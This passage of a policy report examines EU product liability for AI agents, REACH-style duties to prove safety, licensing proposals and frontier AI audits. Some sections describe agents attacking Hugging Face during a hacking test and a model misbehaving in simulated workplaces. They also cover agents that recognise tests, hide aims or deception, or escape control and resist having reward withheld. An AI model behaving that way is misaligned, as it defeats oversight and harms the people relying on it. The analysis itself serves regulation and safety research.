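The last presumption applies when a claimant faces "excessive difficulties", particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, even after the defendant has disclosed its evidence. The court then presumes the defect, the causal link or both, but only if the claimant shows that whatever the court presumes is likely.

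Recital 48 applies this to AI. The claimant has to argue that the difficulties are excessive but does not have to prove it. Nor does the claimant have to explain the AI system's specific characteristics or how they make the causal link harder to establish. The defendant may dispute any part of the claim, including whether the difficulties are excessive.

This makes it fairly easy to show that a case is difficult, but the claimant still needs evidence about what happened. The legislators wrote that they wanted to help claimants "while avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". They observed that national courts often demand a high degree of probability, so they required claimants to show only that a defect or cause is likely.

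The directive does not define "likely". If it means a probability above 50%, the presumption makes a large difference in countries where courts normally want near certainty. It makes almost no difference in a common-law country such as Ireland, where a claimant who shows that a defect is more probable than not has already proved it.

### One kitchen fire and three developers

Suppose Lena, who lives in a country where courts require proof to a probability above 90%, buys an AI agent in 2027 to run her household appliances. One night her oven turns on while she is asleep. A plastic tray on top of it catches fire, burning her and destroying the kitchen. The agent may have misread an email as an instruction to heat the oven. Lena may have scheduled the heating herself and forgotten. Or the oven's switch may have failed.

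She sues the agent's developer. The fire service reported that the oven was on, and the agent had control of it, so the court finds her claim plausible and orders the developer to disclose its logs.

In one version of the case, the developer discloses logs showing that at 2:14 a.m. the agent read a recipe in an email and turned on the oven. Lena can then prove the defect and the causal link without relying on a presumption. If the logs show instead that a timer she set on her phone turned on the oven, her claim fails.

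In another version, the developer has the same logs but refuses to disclose them. The court presumes that the agent is defective. It doesn't automatically presume that the defect caused the fire, so Lena also needs the presumption about typical damage. The articles don't settle how that presumption applies here, because a court can't say what damage is typical of a defect that nobody has described. The sensible solution is to presume the defect that the logs would have helped to prove, which is that the agent turns on ovens without an instruction. A fire is typical damage from that defect. The developer could still rebut both presumptions, most easily by producing the logs.

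A developer might also claim that it has no logs when it does. Article 9 does not specify who has to prove that evidence exists. In *Benavides*, the plaintiffs could prove this only because a hacker recovered the file.

In the final version, the developer never kept any logs. It has disclosed everything it has, so the court can't presume a defect from a refusal to disclose evidence. The court also can't presume one from an obvious malfunction, since Lena may have scheduled the oven. She has to rely on the presumption for excessive difficulties. She can easily argue that her case is difficult, but she also has to show that the agent probably started the fire.

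Suppose investigators used logs from other developers' agents to study similar fires, and found that owners caused 60%, agents 30% and failed switches 10%. On those figures alone, there is a 30% chance that Lena's agent caused the fire, and she loses. But if her phone shows that she never scheduled the oven, only the agent and the switch remain as possible causes, and the chance that it was the agent rises to 30 out of 40, or 75%. That would not normally be enough to prove her case in her country, but it makes it likely that the agent caused the fire. Lena would win unless the developer could rebut the presumption, which would be difficult without logs.

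If her phone burned in the fire, she is left with 30%, and the developer that kept no logs pays nothing. If the developer had kept logs and the agent really was responsible, she would have won whether or not the developer disclosed them.

Keeping no logs can also cost a developer money. Suppose there are 100 such fires and every owner sues. A developer with complete logs pays for the 30 that its agents caused. A developer without logs can't identify the ten fires that switches caused, so it pays for 40 if every owner who did not schedule the oven can show it. If none of them can, the developer pays for none. Keeping no logs is therefore profitable mainly when victims have little evidence of their own. The developer may have some influence over how much evidence they have, for example if it also makes the app on Lena's phone.

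### Choices that the directive reaches, and choices it misses

Lena would have a stronger case if another law had required her agent to be able to keep a log, because the court would then presume a defect even though the developer had nothing to disclose. But the AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems, which probably do not include an agent that runs an oven, and none of them applies before December 2027. The Expert Group's 2019 proposal would have helped her without such a law, because a missing log would have counted against the producer wherever logging was proportionate.

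Recital 46 also refers to products that lack the means to log. A product with a working recorder would satisfy it even if the developer soon erased the logs. The AI Act generally allows developers to delete logs after six months, while a victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally lasts ten years from when the product reached the market, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear. For much of that time, a developer could truthfully say that it has no log at its disposal.

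Unreadable reasoning is less of an obstacle under the directive than in a negligence claim. Suppose that Lena's developer recorded every input and command, but the model reasoned in internal numbers that people can't read. Lena could use the log to show that the agent turned on the oven without an instruction. She would not need to explain why it did so, because an agent that does this is unsafe whatever its reasons. A plain record of actions may therefore be more useful in a product liability claim than a long chain of thought.

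The agent's reasoning matters more if its action could have been reasonable. If Lena had written "get dinner ready for when I'm home" and then come home late, the court might want to know whether the agent had considered the risk of leaving the oven on. If the agent never wrote that reasoning down, the directive treats the developer the same way whether the developer had no alternative design with readable reasoning or rejected one to save money.

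A rule about mass-produced goods may partly make up for this. Under recital 30, a court can find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Copies of an AI model normally share the same weights, so they fit this rule better than cars do. If one victim with good evidence proves that a version of the agent is defective, Lena may be able to rely on that finding, though she would still have to link the defect to her fire.

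### Who can claim, and for what

Only individuals can claim for their own losses, though an insurer that has paid a victim may take over the claim, and an organisation may sue on behalf of several victims. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner used it exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. Lena can claim for her burns and the damage to her kitchen, but not for the defective agent itself.

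Lost money, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability on their own. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries without proof of fault, but not for money the agent loses. The directive therefore does not help Hugging Face or a business whose bookkeeping agent pays a fraudster. It also does not help a job applicant whom an opaque system rejects because of her sex. They all have to use other laws, which mostly lack the presumptions.

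Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does collecting personal data for most purposes other than improving the software. Putting the software in a public repository does not count as selling it. If a company builds the software into a commercial product, that company, rather than the volunteers who wrote the software, is liable for defects in it.

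An AI company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services may not qualify for the exemption. Under the directive, supplying a product for free in the course of a commercial activity still counts as putting it on the market.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer avoids liability if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not by what the manufacturer knew, so a developer cannot qualify for the defence by failing to study its own model.

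The defence may not cover a defect just because nobody can interpret the model, since discovering a defect is easier than explaining it. If testers could have found the oven problem by running the agent through a million simulated emails, the defect was discoverable even though nobody understood its cause. The defence would be stronger if a very unusual email had set off the behaviour and no known test was likely to include one.

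The developer would also have to consider later discoveries. A product normally remains under its manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, and recital 52 applies the test to the state of knowledge during that period. If researchers publish a method in 2028 that would have exposed the problem, a developer that still updates the agent probably can't rely on the state of knowledge in 2027.

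A harder case is a defect that would have been visible if the developer had chosen a more readable architecture. The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect in the product as built, so a developer could benefit from having made discovery harder, unless courts interpret the defence narrowly.

Member states can close this gap under Article 18, which lets them remove the defence for specific categories of products if this serves the public interest and goes no further than necessary. A country could try to remove it for AI systems above some threshold of opaque serial depth, though it would have to notify the European Commission and normally wait up to six months. Finland has long excluded the defence, according to Reed Smith, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

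### Which countries have adopted the rules

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith found that, with less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

Germany's parliament scheduled its final vote for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026) and passed the law that month, bringing the total to at least four (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Sweden's government proposed its law on 15 October (Regeringskansliet, *Stärkt skydd för den som drabbas av skador från bristfälliga produkter*, 2026). Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but its government had not submitted a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky,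 *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but this may not allow them to create a new presumption.

National laws may also differ on the presumption that matters most for opaque AI. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". Reed Smith doubts whether this is allowed, since the directive generally bars member states from setting stricter or more lenient rules.

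The 1985 directive continues to apply to products that were on the market before 9 December. If OpenAI was offering Astra in the EU before then, that version stays under the old rules unless a later change is substantial. Under the new directive's default test, a change is substantial if it alters the model's performance, purpose or type in a way that OpenAI's original risk assessment did not foresee, and if it creates or increases a danger.

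### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for many of the victims whom the Product Liability Directive leaves out. It would have covered claims based on fault. Companies as well as individuals could have used it for any type of damage that national law recognises, according to the Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022). A business that lost money through an AI agent could have benefited, and so could a job applicant who suffered discrimination.

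These claimants would still have had to prove fault, as the European Parliament notes in its summary of the proposal. The court could then have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. If a company had ignored a rule on testing its hiring system, for example, a rejected applicant would not have had to show how that violation affected the system's output.

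The proposal also had a stronger rule on evidence. Under the text on EU Monitor, a court would have presumed a breach of the duty of care if a defendant disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), by the legal scholar Cristina Frattone, adds that victims could have requested disclosure before suing. Together, these rules could have stopped a developer from deleting its logs while a victim was still preparing a case.

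They would not have helped against a developer that never kept logs, because they too concerned evidence at the defendant's disposal. A claimant could have argued that keeping no log was careless. But the missing log would not have caused the harmful output, so the presumption about causation would have fit the claim poorly.

On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because there was "no foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. Frattone notes that U.S. Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, but thinks the proposal was already in trouble. Some members of the European Parliament called the proposal "unnecessary and premature". Axel Voss, the German conservative who led the Parliament's work on it,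 called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" (Kroet, 2025). Voss had worried about overlap with the product liability rules, but believed that they left enough loopholes to justify a separate law, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*.

The attacks by AI agents in 2026 revived the debate. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover testing and development, which would include incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had also defended the Act as sufficient.

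The AI Act may prevent some accidents, but it does little for someone who has already suffered one. Frattone observes that it gives individuals few rights they can use beyond the right to an explanation and the right to complain to the authorities.

### Whether "likely" asks too much

Opponents of AI liability rules fear that the rules will discourage investment. According to the law firm Wiggin, some observers welcomed the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive as a sign that the EU was serious about cutting regulation and attracting investment. It is too early to know whether the Product Liability Directive will discourage investment. The Commission must assess the directive's costs and benefits, including whether companies can still get insurance, by December 2030.

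Disclosure may also push companies to settle weak claims. Suppose a claim for €100,000 has a 20% chance of success, so the expected payment is €20,000. If searching the logs and hiring experts would cost another €60,000, the company saves money by settling for anything below €80,000. Courts can limit this problem by refusing disclosure that costs too much for the size of the claim. Searchable logs would also lower a company's costs.

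Frattone worries about settlements for the opposite reason. Victims who know much less than companies and face unclear rules may not sue, or may accept confidential settlements that hide who was responsible. The only rulings the directive requires countries to publish are final judgments from their higher courts, so a developer that settles early can keep its logs private.

She also warns that the AI Liability Directive's requirement of a "plausible" claim could have overwhelmed victims seeking disclosure. Article 9 uses the same test. Lena could meet it with the fire service's report, but someone whose illness might have come from an AI system's advice may have little more than a suspicion.

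Critics can make a similar argument about "likely". A victim needs evidence to show that a defect is likely, and the presumption exists for people who lack evidence. Lena's case depends on whether her phone survived, which has nothing to do with how safe the agent was.

But a much lower threshold would make developers pay for many accidents they did not cause. If a 30% probability were enough, all 100 owners could win against a developer that kept no logs, including the 60 who turned on their own ovens. A lower threshold is easier to defend if it applies only to developers that could have kept a useful log at a reasonable cost, since keeping one would have let them avoid paying for those 60 fires.

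## Proof of safety before sale: chemicals law and proposals for AI

The Product Liability Directive helps people only after a product has harmed them. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), requires a company to file safety data before it can sell a chemical. Several proposals would give AI developers a similar duty. REACH took effect in 2007, so there is a long record of how such a duty works.

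### "No data, no market"

Article 5 of REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, is titled "No data, no market", a phrase the European Chemicals Agency quotes in its slides on the regulation. Where REACH requires registration, companies must register a substance before they make it in the EU or put it on the market there. REACH also makes companies responsible for ensuring that their substances do no harm. Its stated basis is the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that authorities may act against a serious danger before anyone has proved it.

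Before selling more than one tonne of a substance a year, a company must generally collect information on its properties and uses, assess the risks and send ECHA a dossier, according to the Irish regulator HSA. In *What it takes to prepare and maintain a REACH registration dossier*, the industry association Cefic says the dossier includes how the company makes the substance and how people and the environment can come into contact with it. Larger quantities require more data. From ten tonnes a year, the company must add a chemical safety report, according to GHS Pictograms' *REACH registration step by step*.

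Before REACH, public authorities had to investigate the chemicals already on the market. REACH moved that work to the companies, but ECHA still has to judge the results. It first runs a completeness check on the dossier, without assessing the quality of the data. It may later run a compliance check on the substance's identity and safety information. According to ECHA's *What is Compliance Check?*, some compliance checks cover the main safety information, while others cover only one or a few items.

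ECHA originally had to check at least 5% of registrations for compliance, according to CIRS's *ECHA is to Improve the Compliance of Registration Dossiers*. In 2020 the European Commission raised the minimum to 20% through Regulation 2020/507. Many of the dossiers ECHA has checked were inadequate. In 2016 it made 183 new checks and sent 168 requests for missing information, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017). In 2018 it evaluated 286 dossiers and asked for more information on 211 (74%), according to Assent's *Report Finds Majority of REACH Registrations Missing Data*.

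These percentages exaggerate the problem. *Mind the gap*, from Germany's risk assessment institute (BfR), explains that ECHA checks most dossiers because it already has concerns about them. Suppose 300 of 1,000 dossiers have gaps, and ECHA checks the 50 that look worst. If 45 of those have gaps, the failure rate among checked dossiers is 90%, three times the true rate of 30%.

A project funded by the German Federal Ministry for the Environment screened 1,814 dossiers on substances that companies made or imported in quantities of at least 1,000 tonnes a year. A high percentage lacked required studies or relied on "adaptations", which are justifications filed in place of experimental data. A company may argue, for example, that tests on a similar substance make new ones unnecessary. This argument can be sound, and it spares laboratory animals, but someone has to decide whether the two substances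 are similar enough. The German Environment Agency (2020) also concluded that a considerable share of dossiers did not meet REACH's requirements.

Failing a check has few consequences for a company. A summary of rulings by ECHA's Board of Appeal explains that ECHA can declare a gap in the data, which the company must then fill with a new study or a better justification. But ECHA cannot take the substance off the market over a failed check. Only national authorities can enforce the rules, according to CIRS.

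Suppose a study costs €300,000 and ECHA has a 20% chance of checking the dossier. A company that skips the study pays for it only if there is a check, so its expected cost is €60,000. Skipping the study would be unprofitable only if the company also expected a fine of more than €1.2 million after a failed check. Submitting a weak dossier is therefore much more attractive than submitting none, which would make every sale illegal.

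REACH is still expensive. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2003, it expected direct costs to the chemicals industry of €2.3 billion over 11 years, and total costs of up to €5.2 billion including businesses that use chemicals. It put the possible health benefits at around €50 billion over 30 years, though that forecast was especially uncertain. ECHA's fees rose by 19.5% in November 2025, according to GHS Pictograms.

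A duty to supply data works only if someone can judge the data. AI has an advantage here because frontier developers are few enough that a regulator could examine every major release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five such companies in its comments on a proposed American framework. The framework would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate models before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that CAISI's capacity would limit the requirement's strength.

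No list of tests would establish that a frontier model is safe, and more staff would not change that. ECHA, by contrast, can tell when a dossier lacks a toxicity study because REACH lists the studies it requires, and toxicologists know how to run them.

### High-risk AI as unlawful until justified

In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale (2023) propose that providers of high-risk AI should need a licence before selling it. To get one, a provider would have to show that the system meets requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. In a related paper, *From Transparency to Justification*, they call this a "presumption of unlawfulness for high-risk models".

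Malgieri and Pasquale build on the EU's data protection law, which already makes organisations demonstrate that they handle personal data lawfully. That law generally doesn't require permission in advance, so regulators often act only after people have come to depend on a system. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned the companion chatbot Replika, and many users were distressed at losing it. Malgieri and Pasquale think the ban was justified, but point out that by then both allowing and forbidding the chatbot could hurt people. A licensing requirement would have settled whether to allow the chatbot before anyone became attached to it.

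The licence would cover particular uses. Researchers found tiny tremors, detectable only by machine learning, in the mouse movements of people who searched the web for information on Parkinson's disease. Under the proposal, a health care provider could get a licence to use this method for early diagnosis, but a company that wanted to discriminate against people with the disease could not. Licensing by use is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which the same customer may use both to write letters and to screen job applicants.

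A system could still qualify even if no one can interpret how it works. The maker of a hiring system could run thousands of pairs of applications through it that differ only in the applicant's sex and show that it treats them alike. A developer that kept no record of its training data would have more trouble, because Malgieri and Pasquale also want proof that the data are accurate and that the developer collected them for the system's purpose. Their presumption therefore puts more pressure on developers to document their data than to change how they design models.

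They suggest starting with the largest companies' most troubling practices, for example when a system affects more than a million people. But they would not exempt small companies altogether, since a start-up that scores students can also do serious damage.

### Affirmative safety

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose that a regulator set a maximum probability for each kind of large-scale harm and require the developer to present evidence that the probabilities stay below these limits. Their illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 each for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and for AI systems escaping human control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

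The limits do not specify a time period. If the limit of 1 in 100,000 applies to each model and developers release 20 models a year, the yearly risk could be as high as 1 in 5,000.

The proposals for AI draw a comparison with nuclear power, where a reactor's designers have to show that they expect damage to the core less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate this from the known failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, but nobody has such figures for the parts of a language model.

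Wasil and colleagues would therefore accept evidence about what the model does in tests, what researchers can learn about its internal workings, and how developers trained it. Developers could also show that their company has good security, a culture that takes safety seriously, and a plan for emergencies.

One proposed test checks whether a developer can detect deception in a model. Testers prepare two models that give identical answers to a chosen set of questions. One follows instructions generally, while the other does so only when its inputs suggest that someone is watching. The developer has to identify which is which using only the models' internal workings. A developer that guessed would be right half the time on a single pair, but would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten pairs right. A good result would show that the developer's tools can find deception that researchers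 planted, though deception that arose by itself might look different.

This approach allows opaque models but makes them harder to sell. A developer that can't interpret its model has to use the other evidence to show that the model is safe, and if that evidence falls short, the model stays off the market. An earlier proposal, Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023), would apply the requirement before training to any planned model that needed more than a set amount of computing power.

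### When no safety test is valid

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, *Science*, 2024) argues that the remaining evidence can never be enough to show that long-term planning agents are safe. These are AI systems designed to choose whichever plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long period.

The danger described in the AI proposals comes from training by reward. An agent that tries to collect as much reward as possible has an incentive to stop people from withholding it, and an agent capable enough to stop them might do so. In a 2024 interview with Jakub Kraus of the Center for AI Policy, Michael Cohen explained why this is hard to test for. A tester can't safely give the agent a real opportunity to escape control, because it might take it. If the tester stages a false opportunity, a clever agent may recognise the test and behave well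 until it is released.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that an agent could also wait to misbehave until a particular date or until nobody is watching. Suppose one in ten agents of some type would escape control if they could. If half of the dangerous ones misbehave in a test, a pass lowers the probability that a particular agent is dangerous from 10% to about 5%. If every dangerous agent recognises tests and behaves well in them, the probability stays at 10% no matter how many tests an agent passes.

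Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build such agents above a certain level of capability, and that governments should tightly control the resources needed to build them. A licensing rule lets a developer overcome the presumption against its system with good test results, but this ban does not, because a safe agent and a dangerous one would produce the same results. The reason for the ban is the lack of a valid test, so nobody has to show that a particular agent is dangerous.

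Cohen admitted to Kraus that such a ban would stop some harmless agents. He would relax it once researchers knew how to verify that an agent was safe. He would also exempt systems that only imitate people, and use computing power as a rough cutoff to exclude weaker ones.

Events since 2024 support part of the argument. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, which shows that testing can itself be dangerous. Models have also become better at recognising tests. But tests still reveal a lot. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved often in simulated workplaces, so either it did not recognise the tests or recognising them did not stop it from misbehaving. The case for a ban on this ground is therefore stronger for future agents than for those on sale in 2026, though it may not be clear from the agents' behaviour when tests stop exposing misbehaviour.

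Cohen's research also suggests that developers can choose between designs. He has proposed an agent that works inside a sealed room and is designed to maximize only the rewards it receives before the door opens. It would have no incentive to influence the outside world, but it would be inconvenient for many commercial purposes. Under the *Science* proposal, a developer could not use that inconvenience to justify building an untestable agent instead.

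### Early access or licensing?

No US law requires proof of safety before an AI model's release, but the government began to influence releases in 2026. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, told national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) explains that developers may then ask whether an unreleased model falls under the framework. Lawfare reported in October that the government can get access to such models up to 30 days before release.

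The order states that it does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. But ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, in what the Brennan Center (2026) describes as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

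Critics with different politics called this licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes an approval system that is involuntary in practice, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Just Security published the opposing view that the order creates no licensing system and that the administration could not lawfully create one without authority from Congress.

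Both sides may be right. A court might strike down a formal licence requirement, but a developer that sued would risk losing months of sales and angering a government that can use export controls against it.

The arrangement has a basic flaw as a way of making developers prove safety, because they can't know what they have to prove. The administration finalised its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, and the hacking test is secret. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the complaint that the system is arbitrary and applies only after the fact. The test also measures how dangerous a model's abilities are rather than how well anyone can check its behaviour, so an opaque model could pass while a highly readable one fails.

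### Amodei's outline and the charge of regulatory capture

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

Anthropic, an AI developer, is among those pressing for such powers. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes letting the government block or deter releases that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

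*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added more detail in November. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training as well as risky releases. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei argues that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", but opposes a general pause.

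Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Some on the left share Sacks's worry. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump foolish for saying that no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

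The charge has some force because proving safety would take a larger share of a small company's sales. A $20 million safety submission would take 0.1% of sales at a company with $20 billion in sales, and 20% at one with $100 million. Limiting the duty to the largest developers, as Malgieri and Pasquale suggest for the first stage, would remove much of this advantage. A subtler danger is that a leading developer could influence what counts as proof, perhaps by favouring tests that its own models pass or by opposing a requirement that a model's reasoning be readable. Congress could guard against this by having people with no stake in the companies write the standards.

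In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks also said that it is up to developers to make their technology safe, and that fear of AI is "becoming a panic". His position makes developers responsible for safety without requiring them to prove it to anyone.

### Sunstein's objection to precaution

A ban on untestable agents applies a strong form of the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something risky. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that this form of the principle defeats itself, because bans also carry risks and a rule against every unproven risk would forbid them too. For example, slow drug approval protects patients from side effects, but some people may die waiting for the drug. Sunstein argues that the principle seems to provide clear guidance only because people notice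 some dangers and overlook others.

The objection applies well to AI. A model kept off the market can't help researchers find a treatment, and patients will never know what they missed. RANE warns that restricting American models could help Chinese competitors, whose models may be no safer.

One reply is to limit precaution to catastrophic or irreversible harms. Sunstein accepts a version of this, arguing that when regulators can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, they may reasonably guard against the worst one, as long as they also consider the precaution's costs and the new dangers it creates. The EU's AI Act similarly limits precaution. Teichmann explains in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act combines precaution with proportionality, so it bans only a few uses of AI and imposes few duties on most.

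This version could justify holding back an agent that might permanently escape human control, but not keeping Lena's oven agent off the market until its developer has ruled out every fault, because courts can compensate her for damage to her kitchen and the developer can correct the software.

Even when the risk is catastrophic, the decision to delay a model may depend on numbers nobody has. Suppose that a year's delay would cause 10,000 deaths by slowing medical progress, and that releasing the model now carries some chance of killing all eight billion people. Counting only expected deaths, the delay is worthwhile if that chance is above 1.25 in a million. Experts can't measure such a small probability, and their estimates differ by many orders of magnitude.

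The philosopher Stephen Gardiner suggests preparing for the worst case when the probabilities are unknown, some outcomes are unacceptable and people have relatively little to lose by being careful. The last condition is the most disputed for AI. It is easier to meet when a developer could build a more testable system with most of the same benefits than when a ban would rule out a whole class of agents with no good substitute.

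A delay also keeps the option of release open, because a government can allow a model's release later but can't undo a catastrophe. This is a good reason for caution when research is likely to produce a better test soon. It is a weaker reason if other countries would go ahead during the delay, or if nobody expects a better test.

### What a developer could prove

Testing alone can't show that a risk is very low. If a failure happens with probability *p* in each task, the chance of *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, a developer needs about 3/*p* tests without a failure. Suppose an agent performs a billion tasks a year, and its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe has to stay below 1 in 100,000. The rate per task then has to be below one in 100 trillion, which would take about 300 trillion tests without a failure to establish. Even then,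 the result would hold only if the agent behaved the same way in use as it did in testing.

A developer can more easily show that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites research suggesting that safety cases could rely on such evidence in the short term. But a model that fails a task in testing may still be able to do it, since someone may later find a better way to prompt it. Evaluations therefore establish only a minimum level of ability and can't ensure safety by themselves, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Developers also lose this kind of proof as models improve. The companies that could not rule out in 2025 that their models could help with biological weapons had already reached that point.

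In the longer term, a developer might offer a mathematical proof, which would require finding a precise statement that implies safety and then proving it. AI that is good at mathematics may help with the proof, but it is very hard to state mathematically that a model will never help a novice build a weapon. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify even if inspectors get secure access to the right model.

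A duty to prove safety would amount to a ban on frontier models if regulators demanded near certainty. If they accepted any plausible argument, the duty could become like the weaker part of REACH, the EU's chemicals law, where companies file justifications that often go unchecked.

REACH has a more useful standard for some of the most dangerous substances it regulates. A company that can't show adequate control of the risk may still get permission to use the substance, but only if the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. A similar standard for AI would require a developer to show what its unreadable design adds and why a more readable one would not do. The developer could meet that standard without proving that its model will never fail. It would have to train and test alternatives, at least at a smaller scale, and the regulator would need experts who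 could tell whether the developer had made a serious attempt.

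## Outside audits of frontier AI developers

If a developer must justify an unreadable design, someone must be able to check the justification. Most outside evaluators get the same access as ordinary customers, and developers decide who gets more. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose regular audits in which independent specialists see confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on. Several co-authors have a stake in the proposal because they work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, though they are frank about what audits would miss.

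### What different kinds of access reveal

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that pays invoices. The company claims that the agent can't write working malware, that the version on sale is the one that passed the safety tests, that nobody trained the agent to make its written reasoning look harmless, and that the agent has no hidden aim.

An auditor who can only send messages and read the replies can disprove the claim about malware by getting the agent to write some. Failing to get any is weaker evidence, because a better prompt might have worked. If the company switches off the filters that block dangerous answers, the auditor can also learn what the model could do for someone who got past them. The auditor can learn very little from the replies about how the company trained the agent.

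An auditor with access to the model's weights and activations can train it a little further to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show, or search for patterns associated with deception. In Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment, all the successful teams had both the weights and the training data. The auditor can also check the version customers use for a statistical signature of the tested model.

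The auditor needs documents and staff interviews to check how the company trained the agent's written reasoning. Training logs may show that the company rewarded reasoning that looks harmless, and an engineer may mention something that nobody wrote down.

But if the agent reasons in internal numbers, an auditor with access to every file may be no more able to follow its reasoning than the family's expert was in the drone case. The auditor can still find out why the company chose that design and whether it tested a more readable one.

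### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a claim it could support | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of the model, its chain of thought, a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; anything the company conceals | $300,000 to $600,000 |
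| 2. Moderate | Months; some model internals, samples of training logs and data, staff interviews | The company's own tests give the same results when the auditor repeats them | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Years; all weights, training data and computing records, with the right to examine anything | The company has hidden no training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
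| 4. Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits on training, even if it tried to cheat | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

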